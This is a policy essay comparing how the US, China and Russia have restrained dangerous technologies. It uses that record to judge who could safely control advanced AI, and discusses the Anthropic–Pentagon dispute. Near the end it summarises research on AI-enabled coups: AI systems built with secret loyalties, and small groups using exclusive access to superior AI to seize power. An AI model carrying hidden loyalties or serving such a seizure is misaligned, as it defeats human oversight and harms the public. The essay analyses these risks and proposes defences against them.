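The United States offered to give up its nuclear weapons in 1946. In June of that year its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors. The authority would inspect all countries and punish violators, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working.

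The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months, and discuss controls later. When the UN's atomic commission voted at the end of 1946, ten members supported Baruch's plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Without Soviet agreement, the plan was never adopted.

Each side had reason to distrust the other. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific during the negotiations, and its offer would have let it keep its monopoly until the last stage. The Soviet Union was already building its own bomb, partly from stolen American designs, and did not want foreign inspectors. The offer counts in America's favour, since no other nuclear power has offered to hand its whole programme to an international body. But it did not solve the problem that Patell and Guest describe, because Stalin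 would have had to trust a future American government to give up the weapons after inspectors had mapped his country.

### Tests and fallout

The three countries also exposed other people to harm by testing nuclear weapons. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) counts 45 Chinese tests. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out many more.

| | United States | Soviet Union | China |
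|---|---|---|---|
| Total tests | 1,030 | 715 | 45 |
| Explosive power of tests in the atmosphere | 154 megatons | 247 megatons | 21 megatons |
| Last test in the atmosphere | 1962 | 1962 | 1980 |
| Last known test of any kind | 1992 | 1990 | 1996 |

The United States conducted the most nuclear tests, but Soviet tests released more total explosive energy in the atmosphere. Much of the fallout landed on people with little influence over the government responsible: Marshall Islanders under American administration, Kazakhs near the main Soviet test site, and Uyghurs and others in Xinjiang. In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll exploded with a force of 15 megatons, two and a half times what its designers expected, because they had misunderstood how one of its ingredients would react. Fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died.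 The bomb's designers were among the best physicists in the world, and leading AI developers may also fail to predict what a more powerful system will do.

The Cuban missile crisis and public fear of fallout helped produce the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Agreement was easier because governments could detect most violations from outside each other's territory. China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1980. In 1992 Congress forced President George H. W. Bush to accept a moratorium on nuclear testing. This is one of the clearest cases of a domestic check restraining an American president's use of a dangerous technology.

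But the Senate also rejected the 1996 treaty that would ban all nuclear tests. China has signed it without ratifying it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In February 2026 the American government accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear test in June 2020, which China denied. According to Liang, monitors had recorded two seismic events 12 seconds apart, too weak for them to identify the cause. The treaty provides for inspections that might settle the matter, but it has not come into force, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

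President Trump announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. A US underground blast in September 2026 used only chemical explosives, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026).

### Accidents and the Soviet launch system

Both Cold War powers came close to accidental nuclear disaster. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that one simple switch had kept one of them from exploding. In November 1979 someone loaded a training exercise into American warning computers, which displayed it as a large Soviet attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly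 guessed that the report was false.

The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. Soviet records are much less complete, and outsiders know of very few Chinese accidents. Secrecy explains some of this difference, but China also had fewer weapons and usually stored its warheads apart from its missiles. It still took risks, as in 1966, when it fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead across hundreds of kilometres of its own territory to test the two together.

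From 1985 the Soviet Union also had a semi-automatic launch system called Perimeter, which Western writers call the Dead Hand. Leaders could switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the remaining missiles. Soviet planners considered and rejected a version with no officers.

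Perimeter may have made a mistaken launch less likely, because Soviet leaders who knew that retaliation was certain could wait before acting on a warning. But they kept it secret, so it could not deter anyone. The United States also had command rockets, and at all times it kept in the air a general who could order a launch if Washington was destroyed. Neither country was clearly more careful, and in several of these cases luck or one sensible officer prevented a catastrophe.

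### China's no-first-use pledge

On the day of its first nuclear test in October 1964, China promised not to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. The United States has never made such a promise. For much of the Cold War, it planned to use nuclear weapons first if it could not otherwise stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. The Soviet Union made the pledge in 1982, although documents found in East Germany show that the Warsaw Pact had trained for early nuclear strikes. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993.

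The Soviet example shows that such a promise proves little by itself. China's promise was more believable because its forces were consistent with it. For decades China had only about 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States, too few to destroy American forces in a surprise attack. Poverty only partly explains this. Between 1990 and 2010 China's economy grew about sevenfold while its arsenal stayed at roughly 240 warheads, so its leaders could have afforded many more but chose not to build them. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*.

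China is now changing its nuclear posture. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it had about 620 warheads in January 2026, perhaps 34 of them deployed with operational forces. They cite Pentagon assessments that China has put more than 100 missiles into new silos and is developing the ability to launch before incoming warheads arrive. Its satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert commanders within three or four minutes. A country with such a system can still keep a no-first-use pledge, but a false alarm becomes more dangerous.

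A Chinese government paper of November 2025 repeats the pledge and says that China keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires (Liang, *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) notes that the government paper says little about why China is building up its forces. China may want to be sure that some missiles would survive an American attack, especially now that the United States is expanding its missile defences. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, notes that even if China had 1,000 warheads in 2030, its stockpile would be only about a quarter the size of the present American or Russian one.

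China's record with nuclear weapons is better than the American one in several ways, and it is strong evidence that an autocracy can show restraint for decades. But that restraint depended on what China's leaders thought, and no legislature, court or treaty could hold them to it once they changed their minds.

### Biological weapons

The comparison with biological weapons favours the United States much more. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced them without asking for anything in return, and the army destroyed its stocks over the next few years. His advisers had told him that the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, and that American research might help poorer countries develop a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Nixon made the decision freely, but self-interest and public anger at accidents with chemical weapons made it easier.

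In 1975, Senate investigators revealed one breach, in which the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish poison against the president's orders. The amount was tiny, and Senate oversight did expose the breach afterward.

The Soviet Union and the United States both signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme, hiding much of it within Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. Tens of thousands of people worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Many Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The convention had no inspections, so neither side could show the other that it was complying.

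In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB removed hospital records. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so the outbreak stayed local. A smallpox leak could have caused a worldwide epidemic before the government admitted that anything had happened.

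Biological weapons may be the closest parallel to AI, because a small, ordinary-looking laboratory can do dangerous research, much of the same work has peaceful uses, and an accident can spread across borders. Without any inspections, the United States largely kept its promise to give up biological weapons, while the Soviet Union broke its own on a huge scale. A free press and an independent Congress would have made a programme of that size much harder to hide in the United States.

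There is no comparable evidence about China, which joined the convention in 1984. American officials believe China had a biological weapons programme before then and are unsure whether it ever ended the programme, while China denies having had one. The United States also weakened the agreement in 2001 by refusing to support an inspection system that other governments had spent six years negotiating.

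### Anti-satellite tests

All three countries have endangered other people's satellites. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The radiation it left in orbit disabled at least six satellites over the following months and damaged Ariel 1, the first British satellite. The Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons in space that autumn, and both countries stopped such tests under the 1963 test ban.

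In later tests, missiles struck satellites. Debris from higher collisions stays in orbit longer, because at low altitudes the thin upper atmosphere soon drags it down.

| Test | Approximate height | Tracked pieces | What became of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1985 | 530 km | 285 | All gone by 2004 |
| China, 2007 | 860 km | More than 3,000 | Most still in orbit |
| United States, 2008 | 250 km | About 175 | Gone within two years |
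| Russia, 2021 | 480 km | More than 1,500 | Almost all gone |

China's anti-satellite test was the most harmful and the least excusable, since the danger of debris was well known by then. China's foreign ministry took 12 days to confirm the test, perhaps because the army had not consulted the ministry. Russia's test forced the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, to shelter in their spacecraft. An earlier Soviet weapon, which exploded beside its targets, had left hundreds of pieces of debris in orbit.

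Congress helped restrain the United States. In December 1985, three months after the American test, it banned further tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union also refrained from them. In 2022 the Biden administration promised not to conduct any more destructive missile tests against satellites, and 155 countries supported a UN resolution calling on others to do the same. China and Russia voted against it. The American promise was partly self-interested, because the United States has far more satellites to lose than any other country. Since 2007 China has tested its interceptors without leaving long-lasting debris, so it seems to have learned from its mistake even without a binding agreement.

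### Who left, broke or refused treaties

The United States has often left arms control agreements openly, the Soviet Union and Russia have more often broken them in secret, and China has usually stayed out of them.

| Agreement | United States | Soviet Union or Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty on missile defences, 1972 | Left in 2002 | Built a forbidden radar, then admitted it in 1989 | Not a party |
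| INF Treaty on medium-range land-based missiles, 1987 | Left in 2019 | Broke it, according to the United States and NATO | Not a party |
| Open Skies, on observation flights, 1992 | Left in 2020 | Left in 2021 | Not a party |
| Complete test ban, 1996 | Signed, never ratified | Withdrew its ratification in 2023 | Signed, never ratified |
| New START on long-range nuclear forces, 2010 | Declined to keep its limits in 2026 | Suspended it in 2023 | Not a party |

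The ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START were agreements between Washington and Moscow, so China's column needs careful interpretation. But China benefited from staying outside the INF Treaty, which let it build hundreds of missiles of the kind the treaty banned.

A country that leaves a treaty openly at least gives others a warning. The ABM and INF treaties both required six months' notice of withdrawal, whereas the Soviet Union gave no notice of its biological weapons programme. But in AI, six months might be as long as the entire American lead, and a country that announced its withdrawal from an agreement could win the race before the notice period ended.

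American institutions also make it easier to leave a treaty than to join one. Ratification needs two-thirds of the Senate, but George W. Bush withdrew the country from the ABM Treaty on his own authority, and a court dismissed a lawsuit from members of Congress who objected. Donald Trump abandoned the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying with it. Kristensen and Korda point out that the United States is also violating an informal 1992 pledge by developing a nuclear cruise missile for its navy.

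Russia has done worse than the United States on at least one commitment. In 1994 it joined the United States and Britain in promising to respect Ukraine's borders, in return for Ukraine giving up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. In 2014 it seized Crimea. Any country asked to give up its own AI in exchange for a great power's protection would have reason to doubt the promise.

Treaties with inspections have a much better record while they last. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and watched each other do it. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, by its counting rules, and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Russia suspended the treaty in 2023 because it no longer wanted American inspectors at its facilities, according to Chatham House's *The US and Russia*.

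In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep New START's main limits for another year. A White House spokeswoman said this sounded "pretty good", but the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* reported no known official reply. Trump then turned the offer down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The treaty expired in February 2026, and for the first time in over 50 years no agreement limits the two largest nuclear arsenals.

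The American government wants China in any new treaty. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that China has consistently refused three-way negotiations, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. This is a reasonable objection to equal cuts, but a weaker one to sharing information or capping future growth. China also held only one meeting with the United States, in November 2023, before breaking off talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

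There are small signs of progress. The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised talks on nuclear risks, but set no limits or timetable. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two first make deep cuts. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the United States has been pressing for reciprocal visits to U.S. and Chinese nuclear sites.

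### How well the comparison fits AI

These cases are few, and many involve the same handful of leaders. They also come from a world in which nuclear war did not happen, and if it had, there might be nobody to study the record. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), an adaptation of *The Manhattan Trap*, cites President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was "1 in 3 to even".

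The absence of nuclear war since then does not show that any of these governments managed the danger well. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 percent in every year since the Soviet Union got the bomb in 1949, the world would have had a 46 percent chance of reaching 2026 without one. Even at 2 percent a year, the chance would have been 21 percent.

AI also differs from these weapons in who builds it. The American government owned the Manhattan Project, and nobody could buy its product. Private companies develop most advanced AI and sell it to the public. Ferguson therefore sees two races, one between the superpowers and one between a handful of companies. He compares them with the nuclear arms race and the illegal drug trade around 1960, and argues for a détente between the superpowers based on AI arms control.

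AI Frontiers is more hopeful about verification than the history of biological weapons suggests it should be. Like the original paper, it holds that a superintelligence project would be hard to hide, and it argues that a ban would not disrupt the economy because nobody yet depends on superintelligence. Datacentres are large, which makes AI easier to inspect than biological weapons. But inspectors would still have to work out what a datacentre was running, and the same chips can switch within a day from serving ordinary customers to training a dangerous model. Companies that earn money from those chips would also have more reason to resist limits than the army had to keep its biological weapons.

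Arms control also took a long time. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed their first limits on nuclear testing in 1963, 18 years after Hiroshima, and their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972. They had time to go through crises, learn from accidents and build satellites that could count each other's silos. If the first state with superintelligence gains a decisive advantage within a year or two, its rivals would have to agree on limits before they had been through such a crisis and seen the need for them.

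## What restrains the people who would control AI in each state

If governments cannot agree on limits in time, the only restraints on the first state with superintelligence may be domestic. The best argument for the United States is that its president has to reckon with elections, courts, Congress, fifty state governments, a free press and officials who can refuse an order or expose it. Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin face much weaker versions of these, or none.

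The argument depends on whether these checks could stop a harmful use of AI or only punish it. Suppose a president secretly orders the Pentagon to use a very capable AI system to take over another country's computer networks.

### What could stop the order

Elections would come too late, since Americans will not choose another president until November 2028. The Constitution also bars anyone elected president twice from being elected again, so a second-term president doesn't have to worry about losing reelection. Fear of voters can still restrain a first-term president or a president's party, but only if voters would find out about the order and object to it.

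Courts can sometimes block government action in advance. When President Trump tried to send National Guard troops into the Chicago area in October 2025, Illinois sued, a federal judge blocked the deployment within days, and the Supreme Court left her ruling in place. But a judge can act only after someone sues, and that person must know about the government's order and show that it harms them, so a secret AI operation might never reach a court. In 2013, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not prove that the government was listening to them.

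Courts can also be slow. Trump began imposing tariffs under an emergency law in February 2025, and the Supreme Court ruled a year later that the law did not allow them. The threat of prosecution after a president leaves office has weakened too. In 2024 the court gave former presidents immunity for using their core constitutional powers, which probably include commanding the armed forces.

Congress formally has the strongest powers to block an action in advance, because the Constitution lets it declare war and decide what the government spends. It could forbid a use of AI or refuse to pay for it. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes how little Congress restrained the president in 2025. Trump signed 225 executive orders that year while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters, and his administration repeatedly cancelled or redirected money Congress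 had approved. Impeachment works only after the fact, and the Senate has never removed a president.

US state governments have no say over military operations abroad, but they can refuse permits for datacentres. They also run elections, which makes it harder for a president to stay in office unlawfully. The Justice Department has sued 24 states that would not hand over election records.

A leak could stop an AI operation only if it came before the operation started, and journalists and whistleblowers usually expose a programme long after it has begun. The National Security Agency started collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in 2001. Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave reporters proof in 2013, and Congress ended the practice in 2015.

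Officials can check a leader before an order takes effect by refusing to carry it out, and they are often the last check. In January 2021, Trump planned to install an acting attorney general who would support his false claims of election fraud. He gave up the plan when the Justice Department's leaders threatened to resign together. But presidents can replace officials who resist. In 2025, according to Nord and colleagues, Trump fired the inspectors general of at least 17 agencies and the head of the office that protects federal whistleblowers, and removed senior officials at the Defense and Justice Departments whom he considered disloyal.

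### Where a president needs nobody's consent

A US president can order a nuclear attack without the agreement of Congress, the courts or the defence secretary. Officers check that the order comes from the president, and they may refuse an order that is clearly illegal, but nobody has a formal veto. The military designed this system for speed, because a president might have only minutes to respond to incoming missiles. The same reasoning could lead a government to give one person control of military AI, even for attacks that are not urgent.

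The president also has wide freedom to use other weapons. Trump ordered the 2026 attacks on Venezuela and Iran without a vote of Congress. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and to end the operation after 60 days, or 90 at most, unless Congress approves it. The resolution therefore provides no prior check on a war that lasts only a few hours.

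Government lawyers have also interpreted "hostilities" narrowly. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that bombing Libya did not count, partly because Americans were in little danger, and in 2025 the Trump administration made much the same argument about air strikes on boats it said were carrying drugs. An attack by AI systems would put even fewer Americans in danger. If Congress passes a resolution to end an operation, the president can veto it, as Trump did over Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020.

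A president who declares a national emergency can use more than a hundred special powers. One law allows the president to take over or shut down communications networks after proclaiming a threat of war. Congress can end an emergency, but it usually needs two-thirds of both houses to overcome a veto. The Defense Production Act also lets the president force a company to sell its product, but it is unclear whether the president could use the Act to make the company change that product.

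Secrecy weakens Congress further. The president may disclose the most sensitive covert operations to only eight of its members, who can object in private but cannot block them. For a sensitive military cyber operation, the Pentagon has to notify the defence committees within 48 hours after it happens. The president in the example could therefore lawfully keep the attack secret from Congress until it was over. Congress would have a veto only if it had already written one into law.

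### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government clashed with Anthropic, a leading AI company, over who decides how the military may use AI. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these bans were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the bans.

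In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the label implies that the company endangers national security, while using the Act implies that national security depends on it.

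Anthropic refused. More than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company and labelled it a supply chain risk under two laws.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons without human supervision. It also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, government agencies can already buy Americans' location records from data brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine millions of these records into detailed profiles. The company accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it switch to another supplier.

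The government objected to a private company holding a veto over the armed forces. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other suppliers had never raised them. Government lawyers also argued that the Pentagon could no longer trust the company to protect the integrity of its models.

Even people who want strong checks on the president have some reason to take the government's objection seriously. Nobody elected Anthropic's executives, and a company that can decide which wars its software will support has discretionary power. It would be better for an elected legislature to set the limits. But Congress had passed no law that settled the dispute, and the main American rule on autonomous weapons has been a Pentagon directive, which a defence secretary can rewrite. Allowing "all lawful uses" therefore left much of the decision to the executive branch.

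Because Hegseth had used two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March and ruled against most of them in August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government's lawyers had backed away from their main technical claim, that the company had secret access to its models after delivery. Pentagon officials had also kept negotiating with Anthropic immediately after the February orders and told it they were "very close" to a deal.

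The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government on 25 September by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority considered the label reasonable and took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. In April the court had refused to suspend the label while it heard the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a war.

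The label under the second law therefore still stands. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by mid-November. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

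The dispute is good evidence that American companies can resist their government in public. Anthropic sued the Trump administration and won one of its two cases, and 149 former judges, retired military officers and employees of rival AI companies supported it in court. But the lawsuits were about whether the government could punish Anthropic, not whether the Pentagon could use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and even Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. One company's refusal is a prior check only if every other capable company also refuses. On the night of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said included safeguards on both uses.

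### China

A Chinese company in Anthropic's position would have been far less able to resist. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks they halted the stock market listing of his financial company, Ant Group, which was about to raise more than $30 billion. Ma largely disappeared from public life for some time, and no company sued. A 2017 law also requires every organisation and citizen to assist the intelligence services.

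China's Communist Party controls the courts through committees that supervise judges, prosecutors and police. In 2017 the head of the supreme court publicly called judicial independence a mistaken Western idea. Citizens can sue government offices and sometimes win, usually against local officials, but no court can overrule the party's leaders. The press is not independent either. Xi told state media in 2016 that they must serve the party, and China imprisons more journalists than almost any other country.

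China's national legislature has never voted down a government bill. In March 2018 it abolished the two-term limit on the presidency by 2,958 votes to 2. The presidency is the least powerful of Xi's three main posts, and the other two, party leader and chairman of the party's Central Military Commission, never had formal term limits. But the change removed the clearest sign that he would step down after ten years, and he began a third term as party leader in 2022.

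Other senior members of the party are best placed to restrain a Chinese leader. Party elders forced out Hu Yaobang as party leader in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989. But they removed Zhao partly because he opposed using the army against protesters, so this kind of check can make a government more violent as well as less.

Ministries, provinces and state companies also bargain over policy, and they can delay or weaken an instruction from Beijing. That makes a nationwide programme harder to carry out, but it would do little to stop a secret order to a small military unit. Public pressure sometimes works too. In December 2022, soon after protests in many cities, the government abandoned strict COVID-19 controls that had lasted almost three years.

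Xi has weakened the checks inside the party. By the end of January 2026, purges and investigations had left only Xi and one other of the seven members appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022. Jessica Weeks distinguishes autocracies that hold leaders to account from those that do not, and China has moved towards the second kind, under personal rule. Outsiders know little about what China's top leaders discuss, so some of those leaders may still persuade Xi to change his mind. But it is hard to name anyone who could reliably stop him from using a powerful AI system.

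### Russia

Putin is at least as free from domestic checks. A constitutional change in 2020 allows him to remain president until 2036. The upper house of parliament must approve sending troops abroad. It did so unanimously in March 2014, when Russian troops had already begun to seize Crimea, and again two days before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. At a televised meeting that week, Putin scolded the head of the foreign intelligence service until he gave the answer Putin wanted.

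Russia may have a check on nuclear launches that the United States lacks. The defence minister and the chief of the general staff each have a nuclear briefcase like the president's, and outside experts disagree about whether one of them must confirm a launch. Putin appoints both men, so even if confirmation is required, it might do little to restrain him.

The most serious recent challenge to Putin's power was an illegal armed rebellion. In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran the mercenary force Wagner, sent an armed column towards Moscow and turned it back after a day. He died in a plane crash two months later. A ruler who fears such a rebellion has a strong reason to want weapons that don't need soldiers to operate them.

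### How the three states score

Several organisations turn judgements about these institutions into numbers. V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden, asks experts on each country, usually five or more, to rate hundreds of features of its politics, and uses a statistical model to combine their ratings. Its Liberal Democracy Index covers elections, civil liberties and checks on the executive. Freedom House, an American organisation, scores countries on 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties. The World Justice Project measures the rule of law by surveying households and legal experts.

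| Index | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index, 2025 (0 to 1) | 0.57 | Below 0.1 | Below 0.1 |
| Freedom House (0 to 100) | 81 in 2025 | 9 in 2024 | 12 in 2024 |
| World Justice Project, 2024 (0 to 1) | 0.70 | Below 0.5 | Below 0.5 |

The American lead is large on all three, but it is shrinking. V-Dem's score for the United States fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, the largest one-year fall in American history. Only 36 of more than 25,000 yearly country scores since 1789 show a bigger drop. This placed the United States 51st of 179 countries and below every other member of the G7 group of rich democracies. If the score fell by the same amount in each of the next three years, it would be about as low as China's.

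V-Dem combines an electoral score with a score for checks and civil liberties. Its published formula implies that each accounted for about half of the fall in the US score. Experts rate the conduct of elections only in election years, so the electoral score fell mainly because they rated freedom of expression lower. The measure most relevant to AI, Congress's ability to restrain the president, fell by a third in 2025 to its lowest level in over a century, according to Nord and colleagues.

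Other ratings also show American democracy weakening in 2025, but by much less. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy* notes that Freedom House lowered the American score by 3 points out of 100, and the Economist Intelligence Unit lowered its score from 7.85 to 7.65 out of 10.

Critics suspect that expert ratings partly reflect the raters' mood. Many American academics dislike Trump and might mark his government down for that reason. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng found little evidence of a worldwide decline in more objective measures, such as how often ruling parties lose elections. V-Dem's defenders reply that several experts rate each item separately, and that a leader can weaken a court or frighten a newspaper without yet changing an election result. V-Dem's uncertainty range for its 2025 score is 0.51 to 0.62,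 and even the top is well below the 2024 figure.

Four of the project's five principal investigators have criticised the annual report by Nord and colleagues for inflated language and overstating the global decline. But they stand by the American figures and blame the US decline mostly on weaker media freedom and Congress's failure to hold the executive to account.

For AI, a bigger problem is that these indices don't measure how many people could stop a leader from using a weapon. China does much better in the World Justice Project's ratings for public order than for limits on government power, so its overall score makes its leaders look more restrained than they are. The American score gives credit for fair trials and honest local officials, neither of which would play a part in a decision to use military AI. The gap between the two countries in restraints on that decision is probably much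 smaller than any of the scores suggest.

### When AI replaces the people who might refuse

All three states have depended on people who could refuse an order. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the army imprisoned him and sent others. In 1991 Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. One refusal may not be enough, as the Chinese case shows, but a leader who needs thousands of willing soldiers always runs some risk that too many will refuse.

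AI that replaced soldiers and officials could remove that risk. In their 2025 Forethought paper on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that a secret loyalty built into such systems would remain after other people deployed them in the army or the civil service. A small group could also gain sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion and hacking. Company executives as well as politicians could use either method.

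A simple calculation suggests that replacing people with obedient AI systems would make an unlawful seizure of power easier in both countries, but that the change would be greater in the United States than in China. Suppose that a seizure needs ten people to obey, each deciding independently, and that each has an 80 percent chance of obeying in the United States and a 95 percent chance in China. If AI systems that always obey replaced eight of the ten, the chance of full obedience would rise from about 11 to 64 percent in the United States and from about 60 to 90 percent in China.

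| | Chance that all ten people obey | Chance after AI replaces eight |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11% | 64% |
| China | 60% | 90% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever people in one country are more willing to refuse. China remains more dangerous, but AI increases the danger from the United States more, because the people it replaces there were more likely to refuse.

In practice, refusals are not independent, because one general's refusal can encourage others and a purge can remove every likely objector at once. Xi and Putin have more reason to adopt obedient AI quickly, since each has cause to fear his own officials. But both would have to trust whoever built it, and an AI secretly loyal to someone else might frighten a dictator as much as a disloyal general. A coup by the head of a company is more plausible in the United States, where private companies build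 the strongest models, than in China, where the party watches large companies closely.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check it for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the most capable systems. The United States is better placed to do this than China or Russia, because it has courts, legislators and independent experts who could insist on the checks and examine the results. But they would have to act before the military came to depend on AI, and the Pentagon spent much of 2026 fighting a company over limits the company had placed on its model.

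### What checks at home do for foreigners

Even if every American check survived, it would give little protection to foreigners, who are most of the people an American superintelligence could harm. They have no vote, and the Supreme Court has held that foreigners outside American territory generally have no rights under the Constitution. The law lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without an individual warrant. Anthropic's terms likewise banned mass surveillance only of Americans, and allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms' ban on autonomous weapons would have protected foreigners too, but the government rejected both bans.

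Checks on the American president have sometimes protected foreigners. In 1973 Congress cut off money for the war in Indochina against President Nixon's wishes, which ended the American bombing of Cambodia. But by then the war had killed more than 58,000 Americans, and voters had turned against it largely for that reason. The philosopher Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens who must fight and pay for a war will hesitate to start one. They would have much less reason to hesitate if machines did the fighting and an economy enriched by AI paid for it.

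Domestic checks still have some indirect value for people in other countries. A president who cannot seize permanent power must eventually hand the AI to a successor, who may be more careful. A free press also lets foreign governments learn of a danger that China or Russia might hide.

Some foreign governments have a more direct check on American AI development. American AI companies rely on advanced chips made in Taiwan with machines from the Netherlands and materials from Japan, and any of these three governments could slow American development by cutting off supplies. They would face heavy pressure from Washington if they tried, and they could do nothing about chips that American companies already owned. Their influence would also shrink as the United States learned to make more of the chips itself.

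## What the three governments have done with AI

Institutions limit what leaders could do with AI, but leaders' actions so far are more direct evidence. All three governments use AI in their armed forces and police, regulate it at home and negotiate over it with other countries.

Some of these acts are better evidence of a government's capabilities and intentions than others. A government that uses AI to pick bombing targets has both the system and the will to use it. One that parades new drones may have the drones but not the will to use them. Signing a declaration that contains no duties proves neither, because the government doesn't have to change anything it does. A state's place in the race also affects how much weight its promises deserve. Limits on everyone hold the leader back most, so a state that is behind would propose them whether or not it cared about safety, and the leader has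 the same kind of reason to refuse. It is more informative when the leader accepts a limit or a state that is behind rejects one.

### War

The United States has the longest public record of using AI in war. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to find vehicles, buildings and people in drone footage. Google worked on it until employees protested in 2018. The software company Palantir later built a system under the same name. It combines satellite images with other intelligence, marks possible targets on a map and helps officers assign weapons to them. In February 2024 an American military official confirmed that such software helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria.

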